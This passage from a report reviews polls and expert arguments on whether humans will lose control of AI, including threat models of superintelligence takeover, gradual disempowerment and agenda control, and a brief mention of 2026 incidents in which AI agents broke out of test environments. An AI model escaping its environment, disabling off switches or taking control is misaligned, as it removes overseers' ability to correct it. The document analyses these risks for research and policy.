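The way the institute found its respondents probably raised the estimates. It sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. The report acknowledges that this is likely to over-represent people who already see AI as an important policy issue. A security official who thinks the subject is overblown would have had little reason to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the questionnaire, even for $150. The project was also supported by the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists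 broadly agree that it can be done safely. There is no sign that the funder influenced anyone's answers.

### Permanent disempowerment before 2100

People who work to prevent permanent disaster give much higher estimates of its probability. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the catastrophic risk field, asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as AI researchers' median on two of the three similar questions AI Impacts asked them.

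The question doesn't define disempowerment, and respondents' comments show that they interpreted it differently. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if today's kind of human no longer existed. Another put the chance of extinction below 10%, saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not be bad. The question also doesn't specify AI as the cause, so a nuclear war that ended humanity would count.

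This sample was selected in three stages, each of which may have raised the result. First, people who consider the danger negligible rarely make a career of preventing it. Second, the organisers chose whom to invite, and some critics complained that they favoured people who shared a particular outlook. Third, the published figures include only those who consented. This selection does not show that the respondents are wrong. They may worry more than most people partly because they know more about the danger, as is probably true of volcanologists and volcanoes.

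*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that those least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. As with the AI Impacts respondents who had thought most about the danger, it is unclear whether the knowledge or the worry came first. Polls of AI researchers in general give numbers that are too low if learning the arguments makes people worried, while polls of safety specialists give numbers that are too high if worried people are the ones who learn the arguments.

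The summit's attendees were also worried about what humans might do with AI. When asked how to change the distribution of money and effort, 43 of the 59 wanted more devoted to preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they leaned very slightly towards devoting less to preventing takeover by AI systems themselves. However, they were judging where extra resources would do the most good, so they may still have considered AI takeover the more likely danger but thought it was already better funded.

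### What researchers fear when they talk at length

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, eleven of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies. The interviews were about AI that does AI research, so that each generation of systems helps to build a better one. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

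In 17 of the 25 interviews, the researchers raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. They described laws and institutions falling behind the technology. One professor expected that once AI could complete whole research projects alone, humans would become the bottleneck and companies would do everything they could to remove them. This would be a passive loss of control, with people dropping out of the process.

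In 16 interviews, researchers gave technical reasons to doubt that AI progress would become explosive, such as a shortage of computing power, though only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself. Six interviewees worried that whoever automated AI research first would gain a lead that no one could overcome, and six worried that people would become irrelevant or lose their jobs.

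Like the answers to the UCL team's open question, these counts show what people brought up, not how many would have agreed if asked. Field also devised the categories alone, had no second person check how consistently they fitted the transcripts, and used an AI system to sort some of the answers.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. Seven of them had written papers on subjects such as self-improving AI, eight came from conference workshops on related topics, and ten came through personal contacts or recommendations. This selection favours people who take self-improving AI seriously enough to discuss it for an hour. The team tried to offset this by asking participants to recommend people who disagreed with them.

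The mix of employers mattered as well. Company researchers said that they often discussed self-improving AI at work and that their leaders encouraged it. Academics were more sceptical, and one said that anyone raising such ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers attributed the difference to their first-hand experience of rapid progress. Some also said that firm believers tend to leave academia to join the companies. More sceptical participants said that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. These explanations could all be true. A sample with twice as many academics would probably have sounded calmer.

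### Superforecasters against specialists

None of these polls required respondents to have a record of accurate forecasts. Superforecasters have such a record, at least on geopolitical and similar questions that can be checked within a year or two. If they agreed with the specialists about AI, the specialists' estimates would look much more credible.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI specialists' median was 3%. Individual estimates varied far more, from about one in a million to 37%, even after excluding seven people who answered exactly zero and the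 most extreme tenth of the rest.

The organisers wanted to find out whether argument would bring the two sides together. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then joined an online group made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with a specialist group, and the members debated the questions again before submitting new individual forecasts. The process lasted four months, and participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially changed the other's views.

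Waiting to see who was right usually resolves such a stalemate, but nobody will be able to score a forecast about 2100 for decades. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were answered quickly, and it is unclear how well their skill carries over to long-range questions. The specialists have no record of success on long-range questions either.

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, compares the forecasts with events up to mid-2025. Four of the results concern AI.

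| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its actual score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its actual score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

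On average, superforecasters had given these outcomes a 9.7% probability and specialists 24.6%. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters did so by more.

The evidence that the specialists are also right about extinction is weak. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The institute also found almost no correlation between individuals' accuracy and their views of the long-term dangers.

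The AI results do undermine any low estimate of extinction risk that depended on AI being slow to arrive. Suppose a superforecaster gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 4% chance of causing extinction if it did, for an overall estimate of 0.4%. If recent progress raises the 10% to 80%, her estimate becomes 3.2%, roughly the specialists' figure, although she has not changed her mind about how dangerous superintelligence would be. But a mathematics medal gives a superforecaster little reason to raise her estimate if she had always expected superintelligence this century and simply doubted that it would kill everyone.

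The tournament's question also covers only extinction, so the forecasts show little about who would have the final say.

### Where sceptics and worried experts agree

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive study. To find out why the two sides disagreed, it recruited people with strongly opposed views. According to its report, 11 were sceptical of AI risk, mainly superforecasters, and 11 were concerned about it, all specialists. Rosenberg (2025) later presented the work in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

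The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. The institute had picked people for their disagreement, so neither number represents a wider group, and the selection partly explains the size of the gap.

Together the participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. They focused on questions that would be settled by 2030 and worked out how much each answer should change each side's view. The two sides were roughly twenty percentage points apart, and answering even one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow that gap by only about one point. Most of the disagreement was about things that no one will observe this decade.

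Both groups gave around a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed more about how soon AI would be far beyond humans in everything that matters, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and also counted large falls in human wellbeing or population as bad outcomes, the concerned group's median forecast was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole thousand years.

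The institute came very close to asking about the final say with a question about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The typical sceptic thought an AI catastrophe this century extremely unlikely, but still expected humans to stop being the main influence on events eventually.

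This is some of the most relevant evidence from any of these studies, but it can't support strong conclusions. It comes from 22 people, and no one has a track record of forecasting as far ahead as the twenty-fifth century. The question also doesn't specify whether humans could still overrule AI, as a board of directors can overrule its managers. The sceptics answered in the spring of 2023, and if AI's progress has since surprised them as much as it surprised the tournament's superforecasters, they may now expect the change sooner.

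### A larger panel and a corrected result

Since June 2025, the institute has been running a much bigger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Every month it asks for forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Because the same people respond each time, the panel is good for tracking how opinions change.

The results published from its first three rounds cover AI's abilities, its use in science, and its spread through work and daily life. They include no estimate of the chance that humans will lose control or become disempowered. The closest question was how AI's effects by 2040 will compare with those of earlier inventions. The median expert expected effects on the scale of electricity or the car, and experts gave a 32% chance that AI would be at least as important as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. A forecast of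 AI's importance does not show who will be in charge, since electricity transformed daily life without making any decisions.

The panel's best-known result needed a correction. The institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days and outperforms any human software engineer. According to the first report, the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

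The institute had instead asked the experts to predict what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, pick each scenario as the closest match to reality. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but also certain that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. She should answer 23% for the rapid scenario, even though she thinks it has no chance of happening. The vote share she expects for that scenario would equal its probability only if the panel were sure to be unanimous, making the share either 0% or 100%.

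The second problem was that a scenario can be the closest match without coming true. If AI in 2030 outperforms every software engineer but writes mediocre novels, panel members might still choose "rapid" as the best of the three descriptions. The institute changed the report after readers pointed out both problems in November 2025. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality.

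## What the public expects and wants

Members of the public have no special knowledge of AI and no track record as forecasters. But pollsters have asked them whether humans would control a superintelligence, and have done so more directly than anyone seems to have asked AI researchers. In September 2026 alone, at least six organisations polled Americans about AI.

The survey questions measure what people fear, what they expect and what they want, though headlines tend to present all the results as worry about AI. Someone who buys a smoke alarm, for example, fears a fire and wants to avoid one, but doesn't expect one.

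### Whether humans would control superintelligence

The most direct poll comes from Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm, which surveyed 1,000 registered US voters in late September 2026. The firm told respondents that superintelligent AI would outdo humans at almost everything, including persuasion, strategy and scientific research. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over such AI if it existed, and 58% opposed companies building it.

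This question, unlike AI Impacts' questions about catastrophe, had respondents assume that superintelligence exists, so the result doesn't depend on when they expect it. But 61% is a share of voters, not a probability. If those voters all put the chance of losing control at 55% and everyone else put it near zero, the average estimate would be about a third.

The result is harder to interpret because it combines "little" control with none. A voter who expected humans to supervise little but keep the final say, as a board of directors does, could have answered "little". The definition may also have raised the share who gave these answers, because it mentions strategy and persuasion, two of the abilities an AI would most need to get its own way. Including them was fair, though, since a superintelligence would have both.

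An earlier poll by Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults for a forecast without that assumption, between 23 and 27 October 2025. As Android Central (2025) reports, 63% thought it likely that "humans won't be able to control [AI] anymore". In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence".

If the same people answered both questions, at least 24% called both outcomes likely. Those answers can be consistent, because something can escape control without being intelligent, as computer viruses do. But many respondents probably used "somewhat likely" to mean that they could imagine the outcome happening, in which case both figures are weak forecasts.

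Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports a third majority. In a poll of 1,509 US adults, which the company sponsored itself in July and August 2025, 69% were concerned about "AI dominating humans". The question measured fear. Respondents could say they were extremely (21%), very (20%), somewhat (28%) or not at all (25%) concerned, so anyone with a faint worry had to choose "somewhat" and was counted in the 69%. About 41% chose "extremely" or "very".

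The three majorities are surprisingly similar, at 61%, 63% and 69%. Fewer people should expect AI to escape control than expect it to do so *if* superintelligence exists, because superintelligence may never arrive. The comparison is rough, since the samples differ and the polls span more than a year. Still, many people may be expressing a general distrust of AI whichever question they are asked.

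### Fear and expectation of extinction

Poll results about extinction depend heavily on whether pollsters ask about fear or expectation. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports a national poll of adults about their concerns. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll for *Politico* in which the firm Public First asked 2,064 adults about the size of the risk between 13 and 15 September. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted for the magazine *The Argument* from 29 May to 3 June, on whether extinction was likely.

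| What respondents said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| They were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% | Quinnipiac University |
| There was at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| Humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |

People can be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen even if they think it unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned, as 38% of Quinnipiac's respondents were. The *Politico* figure, which the newspaper rounded up to two-thirds, combines 26% who called the risk moderate, 20% who called it significant and 17% who thought the outcome almost certain. "Moderate" could mean anything from 2% to 50%.

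The voters in Jain's poll answered before the summer's incidents, so some of the gap between 27% and the other figures could reflect a change of opinion, but the question wording probably explains most of it. Only 6% of those voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues. These voters may not have meant their answer very seriously, or they may have felt powerless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who brought up the film *Terminator*, told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

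Much of the fear is also about people misusing AI, which is different from fear that humanity will lose the final say. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use them to do harm. AI researchers also put misuse near the top of their concerns in 2023.

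### Why wanting control does not show that it will last

Majorities are largest when pollsters ask what people want. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

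People with opposite forecasts can both answer "extremely important". One might be confident that engineers can keep AI under control indefinitely and expect the government to make sure they do. Another might think control is nearly lost and want the government to fight for what remains. A majority of eight in ten could therefore come from either an optimistic or a pessimistic public.

What people want can still affect what happens, because voters elect the governments that make laws. But this would preserve human control only if politicians acted on what voters want, companies complied, and someone knew how to control the systems. Most Americans seem to doubt at least the first condition. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that majorities across age and education groups don't think government policy will ensure appropriate use.

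A poll by the AI Policy Institute, which researches advanced AI and public opinion about it, has similar limits. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the results of the institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. The institute didn't say how the switch would work, and few people would object to having one. Whether anyone could build a switch that a superintelligence couldn't disable is a technical problem that public opinion can't settle.

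Eighty-four percent also agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. This statement combines a belief with a demand, so a voter who thought the risk was small but still wanted Congress to deal with it could not answer accurately.

Answers about policy also depend heavily on the alternative offered. The institute asked about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe. It found that 63% chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards. Newspapers could use the same poll to report that Americans want to halt advanced AI or that they reject a halt by three to one. The 58% who opposed building superintelligence in Bryson Gillette's 2026 poll might also have been a smaller share if the choice had been between a ban and strict rules.

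### Expecting what they do not want

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 US adults both what should happen with superhuman AI and what they expected to happen. The interviews took place between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and the survey was published by the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Of the respondents, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed or should be developed only once it is confirmed to be safe and controllable. However, 67% expected someone to develop it, and only 23% expected technical limits or governments to prevent it.

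At least 31% of respondents must therefore have held both views. Some of them may have expected developers to prove the technology safe first, but more respondents expected minimal safeguards than any other outcome.

The survey also asked whether each of a list of possible results of superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it. For AI replacing human decision-making, which is very close to humans losing the final say, 65% said yes, almost the same share as for human extinction (66%). Most people would presumably think extinction far worse, but respondents could only judge whether each result was a good reason, so a barely good enough reason counted the same as an overwhelming one. They had also just read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both "extreme risks" and potential benefits.

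People seem just as protective of individual decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. For each decision, 45% to 54% wanted no use of AI at all. But 72% had used at least one major AI tool, and nearly a third of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. People can therefore become more dependent on AI while opposing letting it make decisions.

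Rasmussen Reports, in partnership with a centre at the Heartland Institute, polled likely voters aged 18 to 39 on a proposal to take power from most human lawmakers and give an advanced AI system control over most public policy decisions. The poll found that 41% supported the proposal and 49% opposed it (*(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power*, 2025).

This result is hard to reconcile with the Rutgers one. The proposal in the Rasmussen poll takes power away from politicians, so some respondents may have been expressing disapproval of Congress. Supporters might also assume that voters could cancel the arrangement, in which case they would be delegating decisions without giving up the final say. But if the 41% figure is roughly right, people could lose control over decisions partly by choice.

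Results for young adults need particular caution. The AI Policy Institute found that voters over 65 were the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, at 73%, compared with 41% of those under 35. But the Associated Press poll found more concern about AI's speed among people under 30 than among those over 60. The polls asked different questions and also sampled people differently. The institute used panels that anyone could join online, while NORC recruits its panel by random selection. Pollsters have often found that open online panels give odd results for young adults, some of whom click through quickly to collect a reward.

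### The public compared with experts

In a 2025 study, Pew asked US adults and AI experts the same questions about how much control they had over AI in their own lives and whether they wanted more. Majorities of both groups wanted more control. A majority of the public still wanted more when Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed them again that June.

The experts' answer is more surprising, because they understand the technology and often help build it. Expertise apparently doesn't remove the feeling that other people decide how AI affects one's life. But that feeling is about personal control, which is different from humanity's control over AI. A borrower has no say in whether a bank uses AI to assess her loan, even if the bank's managers can switch the system off at any time. Someone who wants more control over AI in her own life may have no view about superintelligence.

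Pew's comparison can't show whether the public is more pessimistic than experts about humans keeping the final say. That would require both groups to estimate how likely humans are to keep it. At least one lay audience, though a very unusual one, has answered AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment.

### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent about 13 minutes summarising the case that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with Soares, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

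*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers to identical anonymous surveys at the start and end of the event. The main question used AI Impacts' wording and added an instruction to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. The first survey had 129 respondents and the second had 113. The analysis covers the 89 people who could be matched across both.

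The median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the talk to the 60–80% range afterwards, which Kestin and Soares count as a rise from 50% to 70%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median jumped by 20 points because the middle answer moved from one wide range to the next, so the mean gives a better idea of the event's effect.

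| How much respondents had heard about the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median of 50% before the talk doesn't represent the public's view. The respondents had chosen to attend an event about a book whose title predicts everyone's death, and nearly half described their prior exposure to the arguments as "a great deal" or "expert level". Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares note that 70% of US voters agreed with the same statement in a 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

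The question itself may also have raised the estimates. It asked people to assume that nobody would intervene, which removes one of the main reasons for optimism, since people may expect governments to step in. The answer ranges probably mattered too. The middle option, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which is an easy choice for someone with no idea. Only one of the seven options was below 5%, the median AI researchers gave in 2023. The gap between 5% and 50% therefore doesn't measure a disagreement between experts and the public.

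The change in opinion during the evening is more informative than the starting point. Newcomers moved most, and the ten self-described experts hardly moved, though ten people are too few to show much. Months of debate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also barely changed anyone's mind, presumably because people who already know the arguments have taken them into account. But the Harvard event had no comparison group that heard a sceptic, who might have moved newcomers just as far the other way. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even anonymously. If an hour can move newcomers by 12 points, many of the opinions that pollsters record are probably not very firm.

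### How opinion moved during 2026

The autumn 2026 polls came after several incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, and after public warnings from the heads of leading AI companies. Longer-term trends only partly support the idea that these events caused the high levels of concern.

Americans' general view of AI had already worsened before the summer. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). By the end of September it was 53%, so the incidents and warnings brought no further increase. Gallup and Bentley University also found that nearly four in ten adults said in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, as Semafor reports.

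Other surveys show little change in overall views of AI in the first half of the year. Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% of adults more concerned than excited about AI in June, compared with 50% a year before, a difference that could be due to chance. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel surveyed in February and March and again in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part both times. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, which could also be due to chance. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%. People's views on AI could clearly change, but apparently in response to local concerns rather than superintelligence.

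By contrast, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about extinction rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, but stayed almost level among conservatives, at 45% and then 44%. Part of the overall increase came before the incidents, since YouGov (2025) had already found that concern had risen since March of that year.

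The incidents alone don't seem to explain the change in opinion, since conservatives did not become more worried. Party loyalty probably explains some of the difference, since President Trump has dismissed warnings that AI could destroy humanity. The Rutgers researchers found a similar split in confidence that AI would act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, that confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation.

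Some polling suggests that the public reacted quickly to the September warnings. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, within days of the company leaders' calls for a slowdown. The *Politico* and CBS News polls date from about the same week, when AI risk was unusually prominent in the news. Their results may reflect a lasting change or a brief alarm, and only later polls with the same wording could show which.

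## Reasons experts give for expecting humans to lose or keep control

Polls mostly record how likely people think a loss of control is, and rarely why. The reasons matter because they determine what evidence should change someone's mind. For example, a reliable off switch would reassure someone who fears that AI will resist its operators, but it would do much less for someone who expects the operators to become too dependent on AI to dare use the switch.

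### Why people might be unable to oversee a superintelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, thinks that whoever first builds a superintelligence will not control it for long, if at all. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he names five requirements for meaningful human control. For an AI system that runs a national electricity grid, they would look roughly like this:

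- Comprehensibility: engineers can understand what the system is doing and why.
- Goal modification: they can change what it aims for, for instance by making it put reliability before cost.
- Behavioural boundaries: they can set limits that it keeps to, such as never cutting off a hospital.
- Decision override: they can reverse a particular decision, such as closing a power station.
- Emergency shutdown: they can switch the whole system off.

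People can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. They can also keep one formally but not in practice, as the grid operator did with its right to switch the system off.

Aguirre gives three arguments that people could not meet these requirements with a superintelligence. The first is that control creates conflict, because controlling a system means stopping it from doing some of what it would otherwise do. People would be up against something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and Aguirre expects them to lose, whatever restrictions they impose at the start.

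He also thinks that even if the system's goals matched people's perfectly, the gap in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make human control either impossible or meaningless. He compares humanity to the chief executive of a rapidly growing company who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate her staff do. Her eight-hour day lasts 400 hours for them, or ten working weeks. She can still sign documents, but she depends on her staff to tell her what has happened and what the options are.

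Finally, Aguirre argues that developers might neglect a method of control even if it worked, because companies are racing each other, delegating to machines saves money, and AI systems may spread on their own.

Aguirre allows that developers might, in principle, achieve controlled superintelligence if they worked with extreme care, expanded the systems' abilities gradually and used formally verified systems, whose behaviour they can prove mathematically. But he thinks the industry would have to reverse its current priorities almost completely.

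In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose president Nate Soares spoke at the Harvard event, says it expects human extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like current methods. MIRI argues that AI will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that these are very likely to be the wrong goals, and that this would be lethally dangerous.

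MIRI cites the board game Go to support its claim that AI capability need not stop at the human level. Within a year, AI went from never having won against even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. MIRI also notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that adding computer chips is easier than evolving a larger brain, which has to fit through the birth canal.

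A computer's switching speed reveals little about its speed of thought, because a program may need an enormous number of switches to do what a few neurons do. Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited opportunities to practise, and running a country has none of these. But MIRI's conclusion about the human level doesn't depend on switching speed or Go. It would be surprising if the limit of machine ability happened to fall at the level of the best human scientists.

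People disagree much more about the goals. MIRI's argument fails if developers can reliably give a superintelligence the goals they intend. Aguirre's argument about speed would still apply, so it is more relevant to whether humans keep the final say. Its weakness is that if people want to keep the final say, a perfectly aligned system should have that goal too. It could slow down before important decisions, explain the options honestly and wait for an answer. The slow chief executive would manage fairly well with staff who did that.

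However, a company whose AI pauses for ten weeks while its managers think may lose its customers to one whose AI doesn't. Aguirre's argument about speed therefore seems to depend on his argument about competition, and governments might be able to limit competition by law.

Aguirre's requirements may also be too strict as a test of who has the final say. A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive without understanding most of what the company does, because it can judge the results. But directors are about as intelligent as the managers they supervise, can usually find replacements, and learn about poor results in time to act. Humans supervising a superintelligence might have none of these advantages.

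### Why control might drain away without a revolt

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests largely because they have always needed humans to work in them, and that this reason disappears if AI does the work better and more cheaply.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. This gives even dictators a reason to keep people fairly healthy, educated and content, since soldiers can refuse orders and crowds can revolt. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-run state to today's "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would need its citizens even less.

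Elections could continue, and politicians would still vote on laws, but they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited how harmful ideas could become. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves. The team also describes a milder outcome, in which human culture flourishes but matters little. They compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom now make elaborate traditional art and have stronger ties between tribes, but remain marginal within modern states.

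In the economy, people might not notice the danger in time. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do every task. Until the collapse, workers would have years of good evidence that AI was making them richer.

The state could respond by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but the team objects that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The payments might keep people comfortable but would also make them less able to resist the government.

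According to this argument, AI systems could together leave people with less and less influence even if none had the wrong goals and each did exactly what its user asked. Making individual systems obedient would therefore not be enough to prevent this.

### Measuring the loss

The mathematician Alvin Moon and the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, have tried to make this kind of loss measurable. Their paper, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions. Its central concept is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle a question if its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would end this power. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed,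 how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

A hypothetical committee of five approves loans by majority vote. Any three members can decide a loan, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions. The table shows what happens to these coalitions as AI systems take over seats.

| Seats held by AI | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
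| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, the three humans can still outvote them if they all agree. With three AI members, the AIs can approve any loan by voting together, and the humans need AI support to approve one. The third appointment therefore gives the AIs the final say, but the bank might consider it as routine as the first two.

Moon and Boudreaux call this process AI enfranchisement, one of three ways they think human agency can decline. Another is human disenfranchisement, in which automation removes people from decisions, as when a committee of five shrinks to one person who approves whatever the software recommends. The third is agenda control, in which AI determines which options people see. If software chose which loan applications reached the committee, humans could still cast all five votes, so a count of votes would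 show no change.

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says he considers agenda control the most subtle of the three. People would not know about the options the AI had excluded. He suggests watching for trends, such as changes in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a single system handles. Each act of delegation may be sensible, but thousands or millions of them could leave no human really deciding anything.

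The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides every question. This description would also fit a human dictator, so it matters who belongs to the coalition. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might never regain control if AI systems belong to it. The AI systems would have to agree to return control, people might have lost the skills to exercise it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be very costly.

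People must therefore preserve the means to reverse a loss of control before they need them. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations keep the expertise, institutional knowledge and decision-making bodies required to take decisions back, and assess whether they could do so. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure.

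The model provides a way to measure a decline in human agency, but not to estimate how likely one is. Its mathematics includes an end state, but that is no evidence that any society is moving towards it. Human influence may also be low without being lost for good. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore use one number for how much influence humans have at a given time and another for the probability that they keep or recover it. A patient under anaesthetic, for example, has very little influence but is very likely to recover it.

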